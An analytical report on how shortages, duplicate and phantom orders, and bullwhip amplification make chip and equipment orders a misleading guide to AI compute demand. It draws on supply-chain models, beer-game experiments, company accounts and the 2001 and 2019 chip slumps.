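In a shortage, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a factory can make 60 units and two buyers each need 50. The factory divides its output in proportion to orders. If both buyers order 50, each gets 30. If the first orders 100 instead, it gets 40 and the second gets only 20. The second buyer can restore its share by also ordering 100. Each then gets 30 again, but orders now total 200 units against a real need of 100.

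Orders can keep rising. With both orders at 100, either buyer could get 40 units by raising its order to 200. If a shortage is certain and cancelling is free, nothing in this example limits the size of orders. In Lee and colleagues' model, buyers eventually stop because the factory's output is uncertain and a buyer that orders too much may have to keep the excess. Lee and colleagues proved that buyers would still order more than they would if supply were unlimited. They also point out that buyers inflate their orders this way only when they expect a shortage, so it happens in booms and not in slumps. They warn that order data from periods when buyers do this can have "little or even negative" value to a manufacturer.

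The factory ships 60 units in every version of the example, so its shipment figures remain accurate while the order book grows. But its owner may decide how much to expand based on the 200 units on order.

Deposits and non-cancellable contracts make inflated orders risky. Suppose a buyer needs 50 units, its rival orders 50, and the supplier will have either plenty or only 60 units, which it would divide in proportion to orders. Ordering 100 units instead of 50 gets the buyer 10 extra units in a shortage but leaves it with 50 unwanted units if output is plentiful. If the buyer can cancel those for free, the larger order cannot hurt it. If it has to pay for them, and an unwanted unit costs it as much as a missing one, the larger order is worthwhile only if the chance of a shortage is above five in six. If it loses only a deposit, equal to a tenth of that cost per unwanted unit, the threshold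 falls to one in three.

When buyers think supply might recover before delivery, binding terms should therefore bring their orders closer to what they expect to need. The terms do much less when buyers are sure of a shortage, because nobody then expects to be left with a surplus. Buyers are less sure of a shortage several years ahead, so a non-cancellable multi-year contract is better evidence of what they expect to need than one for the next quarter, though they can still misjudge that need.

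Suppliers have other ways to discourage inflated orders. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later and by up to 15 percent four weeks after that, and then must buy the final amount. A supplier can also ration according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that ordering more doesn't bring a larger share.

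Buyers can also place the same order with two suppliers. Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Benefits of Dual Sourcing with Upstream Visibility*, studied buyers who judge each supplier by how often it has filled their orders. In their model, a buyer orders its full need from both suppliers only if it thinks each one's chance of delivering in full is below a threshold:

threshold = cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of an unwanted unit)

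If a missing unit costs three times as much as an unwanted one, the threshold is 75 percent. Deposits raise the cost of unwanted units, which lowers the threshold.

Double ordering can create the shortage that buyers fear. Suppose two buyers each need 50 units and two suppliers can each make 60. If each buyer uses a different supplier, both get everything they need. If both buyers order 50 units from both suppliers, each supplier can fill one order and has 10 units left for the other. Only half of the buyers' orders are then filled in full. If buyers order double whenever that share is below 75 percent, they will keep doing so. Orders then total 200 units, although the suppliers can make 120 and the buyers need only 100. Harsha and colleagues found that buyers are less likely to get stuck ordering double if they can see how much their suppliers can make.

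AI chip designers can duplicate orders more easily for high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make in quantity, than for CoWoS packaging, for which they depend mainly on TSMC. A designer that wants more than its share of packaging would have to inflate a single order.

### How duplicate orders mislead a manufacturer

Like a compute forecaster, a manufacturer that receives duplicate orders has to infer real demand from inflated figures. Armony and Plambeck analyzed this problem in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (2005), after the networking company Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory. In their model, a manufacturer sells through two distributors. When both are out of stock, some customers order from both and cancel one order as soon as the other arrives. Customers who wait too long give up.

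A manufacturer that is unaware of the duplicates overestimates demand by this fraction:

overestimate = share of customers willing to order twice × share of time both distributors are out of stock

If half of customers are willing to order twice and both distributors are out of stock 40 percent of the time, the manufacturer overestimates demand by 20 percent. With two distributors, the overestimate can be at most 100 percent. The error is largest in a severe shortage and shrinks as capacity grows, so part of the demand that seemed to justify a new factory disappears once the factory is running.

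The manufacturer also mistakes canceled duplicate orders for lost sales, so it concludes that customers are less patient than they are. This makes extra capacity look more valuable. When Armony and Plambeck simulated a manufacturer that repeatedly estimated demand and adjusted its capacity, it ended up with too much capacity. The excess was 20 percent in one example, according to MHL News' *Invisible duplicate orders impact sales forecasts*.

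In the short run the manufacturer can also build too little capacity. A customer who orders from both distributors can take whichever unit arrives first, so the two distributors work almost like one shared stock. When capacity is very tight, this makes extra capacity more useful than the manufacturer realizes. If capacity is also expensive, undervaluing it can outweigh overestimating demand. A forecaster therefore needs to know how tight capacity is and what it costs to tell whether duplicate orders will lead to too much capacity or too little.

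A manufacturer that can match orders to customers can correct its estimate by subtracting the duplicates. Outside forecasters rarely have that information. Even Intel and other semiconductor companies regarded bookings data as irrelevant, Plambeck told MHL News, because they found it too hard to separate duplicates from true demand. The 20 percent figure shows that the error can be large enough to matter, but it can't be applied directly to AI chips, because the model, which Plambeck called "stylized", assumes that underlying demand is stable.

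### A simulated chip supply chain

Order swings were much larger in a recent simulation, *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026), which modeled a four-stage chip supply chain. Each stage follows the order-up-to rule and sees only the orders from the stage below. Across 1,000 simulated demand histories, the variance of orders at the stage farthest from the customer averaged 427 times the variance of customer demand, which makes the standard deviation about 21 times as large.

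A single run of the model, in which the total reached 838, shows where the amplification comes from:

| Stage | Lead time | Bullwhip ratio at this stage | Ratio to customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor or device maker | 2 weeks | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| Assembly and testing | 4 weeks | 1.84 | 2.1 |
| Chip factory | 12 weeks | 10.81 | 22.3 |
| Wafer and material supplier | 8 weeks | 37.56 | 838.3 |

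Most of the amplification occurs at the last two stages, which have the longest lead times and receive orders that are already distorted. Arief found that cutting the factory's lead time from 12 to 8 weeks reduced total amplification from 838 to about 90. If this pattern holds in real supply chains, orders for wafers and materials are a much worse guide to AI demand than orders for servers.

Arief then replaced the artificial demand with 60 months of real semiconductor billings, which are chipmakers' sales recorded by the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics. The total ratio rose about 154-fold, from 429 to 66,076. Arief attributes the increase to features missing from the artificial demand, including the 2019 downturn and the pandemic boom.

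The model generated all of the orders behind both numbers, so neither measures the real supply chain. The second test used real data only for customer demand, and the data it used, chipmakers' billings, are a doubtful stand-in. Billings record what chipmakers sold, which already reflects customers' decisions to build up or run down their own stocks. Using them as customer demand therefore counts some of the amplification twice.

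The results also depend heavily on assumptions about how firms behave. If each firm closes only half of the gap between its stock and its target each period, the ratio with real billings falls from 66,076 to 857. At the first stage, the ratio was 1.12 when the firm based its constant forecast on its own demand history, but averaged 151 when every simulated firm used the same overall average as its forecast.

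The model also assumes that suppliers have unlimited capacity, so its figures do not apply to shipments from a factory already running at full capacity. This assumption also rules out the rationing game, which would inflate orders further in a shortage. The simulation supports the claim that long lead times and several layers of forecasting can produce very large swings in orders, but forecasters cannot use its figures to decide how much to discount real orders.

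## What laboratory games show about over-ordering

Lee and colleagues' theory explains how orders can swing more than demand even when buyers make no mistakes. Researchers have used the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from MIT, to study the mistakes that real buyers make. Because the researchers set customer demand themselves, they can tell how much of the swing in orders comes from the players.

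### The beer game

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each supplying the one before it. Every week, each player receives a shipment, fills the latest order as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order. Unfilled orders go into a backlog. Goods arrive at least four weeks after a player orders them (three at the factory), and later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case in the backlog costs $1. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

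Sterman (1987), *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, is a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. In its games, customer demand changed only once, rising from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5. Sterman collected 48 games over four years and discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors, leaving 11 games with 44 players, who were MIT students and business executives. The most extreme games were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the remaining ones may understate the swings a little.

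The average team's costs were $2,028, while a simulated team that had the same information and followed a well-chosen ordering rule had costs of $204.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak orders, cases a week | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of the peak | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

Customers bought 4 more cases a week, but factories' weekly orders rose by 28 cases at their peak. Some overshoot made sense, because players needed more cases on order to meet the higher demand and had to rebuild the stock that ran down while they waited for deliveries. But orders peaked 11 to 16 weeks after demand rose, though it had stayed constant since. Orders collapsed when the excess beer arrived.

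After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a rise to a peak of 12 to 40 cases a week, followed by a steep fall. Most players had never seen customer demand, so they inferred it from what happened at their own stage, much as a compute forecaster might infer AI demand from chip orders. They mistook their team's overreaction for a boom and bust among customers.

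### The ordering rule

Sterman found that a simple rule explained, on average, 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders:

order = expected demand + a × [(target stock − stock) + b × (target on order − amount on order)]

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The terms are:

- *Expected demand* is the player's forecast of incoming orders. Each week it moves part of the way toward the latest order.
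- *Stock* is the number of cases on hand minus the backlog. Players' target stock seems to have stayed close to the 12 cases they started with.
- *Amount on order* is the beer that a player has ordered but not yet received. The target is the amount needed to keep deliveries coming at the desired rate.
- *a* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week. It averaged 0.26.
- *b* is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. It averaged 0.34.

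When a and b both equal 1, the formula becomes the order-up-to rule, which gave the lowest costs in Sterman's simulations. Only five of the 44 players accounted for more than two thirds of the goods they had on order. Sterman compares ignoring those goods to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't arrived.

Suppose a player expects demand of 8 cases, is 20 cases short of the target stock, and has 20 more cases on order than usual. The extra cases will fill the gap, so the player should order 8. A player who closes a quarter of the gap each week but counts only a third of the goods on order will order about 11. If that player ignores the goods on order, they will order 13 and will probably over-order again the next week, because the shortage will still be there.

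Two of the factories show how much it matters to account for goods on order. One ignored them completely. When its distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, it raised its own from 4 to 50, and it later had 69 cases in stock. The other took full account of its goods on order. Its distributor's orders reached 50 cases, but its own rose only 85 percent as much.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret over-ordering in laboratory games. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* attributes the amplification to players aiming for too much stock. On that account, their ordering rule keeps their own costs low given the information they have, but makes demand look more variable to their suppliers. The competing explanations suggest different remedies, but under either, orders are a poor guide to final demand.

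### When players know the demand

Sterman's players had a reasonable excuse for over-ordering, because they had to guess what customers would do. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed most of that excuse. They told 44 business students that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this information on the board throughout the game. Production was unlimited, prices were fixed, and no buyers competed for the same supply. In theory, each player should have passed on the orders they received unchanged.

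The variance of orders increased in 27 of 33 comparisons between neighboring stages. Factories' orders had 5.4 times the variance of retailers' orders, almost the same as the 5.5 in Sterman's games. The demand patterns differed, so the comparison is rough, but knowing the range of demand does not seem to have helped much. An extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases on average, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. All 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to stock.

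Croson and Donohue then ran the game with another 44 students, who could see the stock and backlog of everyone on their team.

| Variance of orders | Stocks hidden | Stocks visible | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

When stocks were visible, the players farthest from the customer improved most, probably because they could see what the players they supplied would soon need. But 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to goods on order. The evidence for an overall improvement is also modest. If visible stocks made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in 18.

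Experience may help more. Croson and Donohue ran an informal version of the first game with logistics professionals and kept the results of four teams. The variance of the factories' orders was about 2.3 times that of the retailers', less than half the ratio for students. But many of the players already knew the game, and 15 of the 16 still gave too little weight to goods on order.

### Hoarding when there is no shortage of supply

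Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, made the task even easier. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, everyone knew it, and the game started in balance. A team could minimize its costs if every player ordered 4 cases weekly. Orders still swung, and the swings grew from stage to stage.

The players didn't know what their teammates would do, and some may have ordered extra as protection. Consistent with this, orders became steadier when the researchers told everyone the best ordering rule, and when they replaced a player's teammates with computers that followed it. Giving each player some spare stock at the start also made orders steadier. A company that seems to hold too much stock may therefore be protecting itself against erratic partners, and the stock may even make its orders steadier.

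In *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, Sterman and Dogan (2015) looked for hoarding and phantom orders in an extension of this experiment. Phantom orders can be rational when buyers compete for scarce supply, as in the rationing game, but here players faced no competing buyers and no limit on production. Even so, 22 percent of players placed orders of more than 100 cases, over 25 times the customer demand of 4 cases.

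These players responded to late deliveries by raising both their target stock and their orders. The larger orders overwhelmed their suppliers and slowed deliveries further, which seemed to confirm that the players had been right to order more. Sterman and Dogan speculate that the urge to hoard evolved as a response to scarcity and that stress can trigger it even when hoarding makes no sense.

The reason for hoarding affects what a supplier should do about it. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, gives the example of limits on gasoline purchases during a shortage. Limits should reduce demand if drivers are hoarding strategically, but if they are hoarding out of fear, limits may convince them that the shortage is real and make it worse.

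### Language models as players

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles for 24 weeks. Customers again bought between 0 and 8 cases a week, but only the retailer had this information, and each stage could handle at most 20 cases a week. The researchers gave the models one of three approaches to risk: cautious (put secure stock first), neutral (balance the costs of stock and backlog) or risk-seeking (keep stock low). In half the settings, each model also received data on its supplier's stock, backlog and delivery times.

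| Variance of factory orders, as a multiple of customer demand variance | No shared information | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54,216 | 378 |
| Neutral | 109 | 6.3 |
| Risk-seeking | 246 | 112 |

Shared information reduced the swings at the factory in every case, but it made risk-seeking retailers' and wholesalers' orders more variable. The figure of 54,216 implies that the cautious factory's weekly orders had a standard deviation of well over 500 cases, even though it could make only 20, so its orders would be useless as a forecast of production.

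Wang and colleagues used models available in early 2025, which newer ones have far surpassed, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would manage purchasing. They do show that the outcome is very sensitive to the players' attitude, since changing it from neutral to cautious multiplied the variance of factory orders by about 500.

### What carries over to AI chips

Laboratory games show that people tend to over-order when deliveries are slow, even when they have no good reason to. The games don't measure the size of this effect in the chip industry. Amplification varied widely with the players and the rules, so the ratios from these games are not a sound basis for discounting real chip orders.

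Several differences suggest that AI chip buyers would do better than the students. A few large companies place most of the orders, and their procurement staff keep track of what is due to arrive. Buyers talk to suppliers directly and can share forecasts, whereas the players had to stay silent. Buyers also have months to check a large order, while Sterman's teams played about 36 simulated weeks in roughly 90 minutes.

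Large buyers also have far more money at stake, and prepayments make them commit some of it early. Sterman's players bet $1 each, and Croson and Donohue's students earned between $5 and $25. It is unclear whether higher stakes would help much. Sterman cites earlier experiments in which higher rewards did not significantly improve people's decisions and sometimes made them worse.

Binding contracts may reduce over-ordering less than they seem to, because they discourage deliberate exaggeration but do much less to prevent honest overestimates. Players in these games could not cancel orders and had to pay to store whatever arrived, but they still over-ordered.

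The longer delays in chipmaking could make the problem worse. If orders take half a year to become working compute, a buyer has about 26 weeks of demand on order, compared with four weeks in the game, so ignoring the same share of those orders would cause a much larger error. When an order requires a new fab, the wait is three to five years, and the buyer may see no relief from a shortage until long after suppliers have started building enough capacity to end it.

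Sterman suspected that the problem arises across an industry because each company knows little about what its competitors have ordered or plan to build, not because real managers forget their own orders. He named electronic components as one of the markets prone to such instability. A cloud company knows how many chips it has on order, and a memory maker knows its own expansion plans, but neither knows the industry total, so each may respond to the same shortage as if no other company were doing so.

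## How common amplification is in company records

In Croson and Donohue's beer games, the variance of orders grew by a factor of about 1.75 at each stage between the retailer and the factory. Real companies seem to amplify less. In the accounts of thousands of American firms, the average bullwhip ratio is about 1.16, and a third of the firms do not amplify at all. But company accounts leave out canceled orders, which were very common in the one part of the chip industry where researchers have counted them.

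### Industry totals and single firms

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) used monthly Census Bureau data on 75 American industries to compare the variance of the goods flowing into each industry with the variance of its sales. Wholesale industries amplified swings in demand, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Manufacturers' demand was not much more volatile than retailers' demand, which is surprising if swings grow at every step up the supply chain.

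Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, found more amplification in the quarterly accounts of single companies. Their final sample covered 4,297 public American firms between 1974 and 2008. Accounts do not list orders, so they used the cost of goods sold as a measure of demand and estimated orders from changes in stock:

orders = cost of goods sold + increase in inventory

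For example, a firm that sold goods costing $100 million and added $10 million to its inventory would count as having ordered $110 million. By this measure 65 percent of firms amplified. The median bullwhip ratio was 1.07, and the averages varied by type of business:

| Type of firm | Average bullwhip ratio |
|---|---|
| All firms | 1.16 |
| General merchandise stores | 0.73 |
| All retailers | 0.97 |
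| Wholesalers | 1.18 |
| All manufacturers | 1.20 |
| Industrial machinery makers | 1.28 |
| Electronic equipment makers | 1.29 |

Electronic equipment includes chips, and industrial machinery includes the tools that make them. Both have above-average ratios, but a ratio of 1.29 means the standard deviation of orders is only about 14 percent larger than demand's. Bray and Mendelson note that the ratios of successive firms roughly multiply, so four firms in a row with a ratio of 1.29 would have a combined ratio of about 2.8. The average in Arief's simulated chip supply chain is 427.

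An industry's average amplification is a poor predictor of any one company's. Amplification averaged 16 percent across all firms, but only 24 percent of firms were between half and twice that figure. Teradyne, which makes electronic test equipment, had a ratio of 1.64. Average amplification fell by a third after 1995, though the decline among electronic equipment makers was small enough that it could be due to chance.

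Bray and Mendelson removed each firm's long-run trend before measuring its swings. Their ratios therefore can't show whether orders exaggerate the trend itself.

### Why the two studies disagree

Seasonal demand explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a toy maker sells 50 units in each of the first three quarters and 250 in the fourth. If it makes 100 units every quarter and stores the surplus, its production does not vary, so its bullwhip ratio is zero. Many firms smooth predictable peaks this way but overreact to surprises, and the smoothing can hide the overreaction. In Cachon and colleagues' data, 39 of the 75 industries amplified before seasonal adjustment and 61 did afterwards. Rapid growth has driven AI chip demand more than the time of year has, so the adjusted count is probably more relevant.

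Adding firms together also hides amplification. If one chip designer raises its orders by 20 units in a month when another cuts its orders by 20, the changes cancel out in the total. Seasonal peaks affect most firms at once, so they remain in the total. Bray and Mendelson tested this by combining their firms into increasingly broad industries. Average amplification fell from 15.8 percent for single firms to 5.5, 1.2 and finally −1.7 percent. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* reports a similar result from one manufacturer's weekly records, where combining products, places and periods hid amplification.

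This may not be the whole explanation. Bray and Mendelson found average amplification of 11 to 13 percent when they applied their own measure to Cachon and colleagues' industry data. Their measure uses swings in the level of orders and sales, while Cachon and colleagues had measured swings in growth rates. A few industries with strong amplification could also raise the average even if nearly half of all industries smooth.

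Both studies have a limitation that matters more for AI chips. They estimate orders from the goods that firms took in or produced, so they miss orders that the supplier never filled or the buyer canceled, including phantom orders. Chen, Luo and Shang (2017), in *Measuring the bullwhip effect*, found that the gap between ratios based on orders and ratios based on shipments depends partly on how reliably the supplier delivers. In a shortage, suppliers deliver less reliably, so shipments reflect what buyers ordered less accurately.

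Accounts also record money rather than units. If the price of memory rises by half and a chip designer buys the same number of stacks, its purchases rise by 50 percent in dollars with no increase in compute. The same problem affects any supply commitment that a company reports in dollars.

Even an accurate ratio may be a poor measure of the harm that order swings cause. Chen and Lee (2012), in *Bullwhip Effect Measurement and Its Implications*, showed that limited capacity, batching and seasonality all affect the ratio. They argued that it can be completely uninformative about costs without details such as lead times. Suppose a chipmaker always orders 12 machines in December and tells its supplier a year ahead. Its orders vary a lot, but the supplier can plan for them. If another chipmaker orders about one machine a month but often changes the order just before delivery, its orders vary less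 but probably cause more trouble.

Chen and Lee therefore suggested measuring how uncertain orders are as well as how variable they are. Bray and Mendelson similarly separated demand changes by how early firms could foresee them. With seasonal swings excluded, about half of the amplification came from changes that firms learned of less than a quarter ahead. But 30 percent came from changes they could foresee more than three quarters ahead, so early information does not prevent amplification.

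### Hoarding in a supermarket chain

Neither study shows how much amplification comes from buyers competing for scarce supply. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) measured this at a Chinese supermarket chain, using daily records from 2011 to 2014 for 73 large stores and the warehouse that supplied them. The products were household goods such as detergent, drinks and toilet paper.

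The warehouse filled 95 percent of orders when its stock of an item was normal, but only 36 percent when stock was in its lowest tenth. Store staff could see the warehouse's stock on the screen where they placed orders. When that stock was low, the chance that a store would order an item on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 percent. The difference remained after Bray and colleagues controlled for sales, prices and the following week's demand. Two store managers readily confirmed that stores ordered this way and regarded it as part of the job.

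The stores wanted the extra goods and took delivery, so this was capacity hoarding rather than phantom ordering. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, and almost always either in full or not at all, so a store could not get a larger share by exaggerating its order.

To estimate the effect of hoarding, Bray and colleagues simulated the same stores without any view of the warehouse's stock. They concluded that hoarding had raised the standard deviation of orders, relative to that of demand, by 11 percent for a single product in a single store and by 19 percent for a product's total orders across all stores. For shipments relative to sales, the increases were 6 and 7 percent, respectively.

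Hoarding accounted for only about a tenth of the total bullwhip effect, mostly because batching was so large. One store sold at most six packs of a milkshake a day but received them in multiples of nine. The median bullwhip ratio for orders was about 24, far above any ratio in the company accounts, because Bray and colleagues counted daily units of individual products. A compute forecaster who works with annual totals can ignore most of this amplification.

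Hoarding had a larger effect on the total than on single stores. Most differences between buyers cancel when a forecaster adds up their orders, but hoarding did not, because the stores were all reacting to the same low stock. Cloud companies that hear the same news of a memory shortage may also order early at the same time. Industry totals would then be inflated too, so a forecaster could not correct the error by using them.

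Better information made matters worse among the supermarkets, but in Croson and Donohue's games, seeing stock levels seemed to steady players' orders. The supermarkets may have reacted differently because they were competing for the same goods, unlike the players. Public reports that a supplier is nearly sold out could therefore encourage hoarding.

Bray and colleagues also looked for evidence behind the well-known stories of phantom orders at Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola and Cisco. They found managers' suspicions and press reports but no data on how many orders were false. A Cisco executive said the company had known about multiple orders but not how many there were. The stories make phantom orders plausible, but forecasters can't use them to estimate the number of false orders.

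### Soft orders for chipmaking equipment

The evidence closest to AI chips comes from chipmaking equipment. Chipmakers tell toolmakers which machines they expect to buy, often two years or more ahead. Each of these forecasts, called a soft order, specifies a machine and a delivery date but does not oblige the chipmaker to buy. The chipmaker usually places a firm order only three to six months before delivery. Toolmakers often need longer than that, so to deliver on time they have to start work before the firm order arrives.

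This arrangement encourages chipmakers to request more machines than they need. A missing machine can hold up an entire fab, which industry observers estimate costs more than $100,000 an hour, while canceling a soft order costs the chipmaker nothing directly.

Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed 143 soft orders from a large chipmaker to one of its main suppliers. The chipmaker canceled 43 and changed the delivery date of another 76, so only 24 went ahead as planned. The supplier largely ignored the forecasts. Cohen and colleagues inferred from when it started work that it treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay.

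*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 orders that one of the world's largest chipmakers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Of the soft orders, 53 percent became firm orders. The average order's delivery date moved by a total of 3.8 months, counting moves in both directions.

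The 47 percent that the chipmaker canceled doesn't measure exaggeration, because the period spans the end of the dot-com boom and the start of the slump, and the chipmaker may have honestly expected to need many of those machines. It could also have canceled because its existing machines turned out to be more productive than expected. A forecaster who counted soft orders as future capacity would have made the same error whatever the reason.

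Suppliers delivered later when the chipmaker had canceled more of its recent orders with them. The effect was much stronger when the equipment industry was booming and suppliers had other customers for their capacity. In those periods, each percentage-point increase in the cancellation rate added about 1.6 days to the delivery time, so a 20-point increase would add about a month. For each month that the chipmaker moved an order's delivery date, the machine also took about a week longer to arrive.

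The chipmaker, in turn, canceled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as retaliation on both sides. They say that one week of lateness raised the chance of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but the coefficient in their model implies about 5 points for a whole month, so the size of the chipmaker's response is unclear. A chipmaker might also place extra soft orders with a slow supplier to protect itself, not to punish the supplier. Either way, late deliveries and unreliable orders could reinforce each other, as they did in Sterman and Dogan's experiment.

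All of these orders came from one chipmaker, so the study compares that chipmaker's history with different suppliers. It can't show whether suppliers treat honest buyers better than buyers who exaggerate. This chipmaker was also unusually powerful, so smaller ones might not get such generous terms.

The suppliers' caution limits how far inflated orders can distort capacity. A toolmaker that discounts soft orders will build fewer unwanted machines, but it will be late when the demand is real. Inflated orders can therefore lead to too little chipmaking capacity as well as too much.

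### How much to discount orders for AI chips

These records support a starting assumption that non-binding orders for chips and equipment overstate eventual purchases, especially in a shortage. They don't provide a standard discount to apply to those orders. The two equipment studies covered the same industry in similar years, but their cancellation rates were 30 and 47 percent. The company accounts show that firms also differ widely in how much they amplify swings in demand.

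The discount should depend on how firmly the buyer has committed. NVIDIA's supply commitments are contractual, so they are closer to firm orders, and applying the cancellation rates for soft orders would discount them far too heavily. The customer forecasts that Kress described in August 2026 (a doubling in a year, against supply growth of about 70 percent) are closer to soft orders.

If customers' real needs were 10 percent below those forecasts, demand would still exceed supply and NVIDIA's shipments would not change. At 15 percent below, demand would equal supply. At 30 percent below, which matches the lower of the two cancellation rates for equipment, demand would grow by only 40 percent, and a forecast based on NVIDIA's supply would be too high.

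## What past chip booms did to orders and to shipments

Chip buyers have over-ordered several times before, so past slumps give some idea of how far each supply figure can fall. In 2001, 2019 and 2023, annual chip revenue fell by 32, 12 and 8 percent, while the number of chips sold fell by roughly 19, 8 and 4 percent. Orders for chipmaking equipment fell much further, by two thirds in 2001. Revenue and orders therefore exaggerated the drop in output, partly because suppliers cut prices to keep selling. But some factories cut output by at least as much as their revenue fell, so a forecaster can't assume that output will hold steady through a slump.

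### The telecom bust of 2000 and 2001

In 2000, telephone companies and internet businesses were ordering networking equipment faster than manufacturers could supply it. Cisco, the leading maker, ran short of memory and optical components, according to strategy+business. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said in a company statement (Cisco, 2001) that demand had exceeded expectations for most of 2000, so Cisco had kept adding inventory and capacity. Some of that demand came from customers who had ordered the same equipment from several distributors. When real orders dried up, Cisco went on buying, and its stock of raw parts more than quadrupled between the third and fourth quarters of 2000.

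Solectron, then the largest contract manufacturer of electronics, built equipment for Cisco, Ericsson, Lucent and their main rivals. According to DQ India's *Why the Supply Chain Broke Down*, a reprint from BusinessWeek, Solectron could tell in the fall of 2000 that its customers' combined forecasts exceeded what the market could support, even under the most optimistic assumptions, because each customer was planning for explosive growth. The customers told Solectron to keep producing as fast as it could and promised to pay for any excess materials. When they finally cut their orders, it was too late to stop deliveries from all 4,000 of Solectron's suppliers, and the company ended up with $4.7 billion of inventory.

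Cisco's sales fell 36 percent in two quarters, from $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001 to $4.3 billion in the quarter to July (Cisco 2002). By the quarter to April 2002, sales were 2 percent higher than a year earlier but still 28 percent below the January 2001 peak. Annual figures hid most of the fall. Sales rose 18 percent in the fiscal year that ended in July 2001, because that year also included the last months of the boom.

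In the spring of 2001, Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for goods it did not expect to sell and for purchases it had promised to make. By the end of July it had dealt with $572 million of the total:

| What happened | Part of the charge |
|---|---|
| Cisco scrapped the goods | $105 million |
| Cisco sold the goods | $89 million |
| Cisco used the goods after all | $49 million |
| Cisco settled promises to buy | $329 million |

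Cisco sold or used 57 percent of the goods in the first three rows, by value, although it had written them off. It did not expect to use the rest. It had set aside $329 million for its purchase commitments but settled them for $129 million less. This suggests that a buyer in trouble can sometimes get out of supply commitments like NVIDIA's for less than their full cost, and the supplier may then never make the goods.

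Forecasters were slow to see how far chip sales would fall in 2001. In May, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) expected revenue to fall by 13.5 percent that year, but in October it changed its forecast to a 32.1 percent drop (Semiconductor Digest, 2001). The October forecast was close to the actual drop, from $204 billion in 2000 (The Register, 2001) to $139 billion in 2001 (Vision Systems Design, *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*).

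The fall was larger further up the supply chain. Sales of chipmaking equipment dropped 41 percent, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). New orders fell even more, because sales still included machines that chipmakers had ordered earlier. In the last quarter of 2001, orders were down 67 percent from a year earlier, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*. The accelerator effect predicts such a fall when chipmakers no longer need to expand.

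The number of chips sold fell by 19 percent in 2001, the largest annual decline in IC Insights' *Semiconductor Units To Rebound, Exceed 1 Trillion Devices Again in 2020* (2020), which covers the years since 1978. Average revenue per chip also fell by about 16 percent.

Companies differed in how much of the damage came from lower prices. AMD sold more than 7.7 million PC processors in the third quarter of 2001, matching its record from the previous quarter, while competing aggressively on price. Intel's *Financial summary* attributes the halving of its operating results that year to lower volumes as well as lower prices, so some of AMD's sales may have come at Intel's expense. At the memory maker Micron, sales in the quarter to May 2001 were 47 percent lower than a year earlier, but its cost of goods sold was 23 percent higher. This suggests Micron was still shipping a lot of memory and losing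 money on it. The costs may also include write-downs of unsold stock, so they don't show how much memory it shipped.

### Memory and graphics cards, 2017 to 2019

The next cycle centered on memory. Cloud companies and phone makers bought heavily in 2017 and early 2018, then used up their stocks before buying again. IC Insights found that total chip shipments grew 12 percent in 2017 and 7 percent in 2018, then fell 8 percent in 2019. WSTS found that chip revenue fell 12 percent, from about $469 billion in 2018 to $412 billion in 2019. Memory revenue fell by about a third, which accounted for roughly nine tenths of the total decline.

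Memory output fell much less than memory revenue. Chipmakers bought 7 percent less silicon by area in 2019, a decline that SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, linked to memory (*2019 Global Silicon Shipments Dip From 2018 Record High*, 2020). Memory makers were also fitting more data onto each square inch, so the amount of memory they produced fell by less than the area of silicon they used, if it fell at all.

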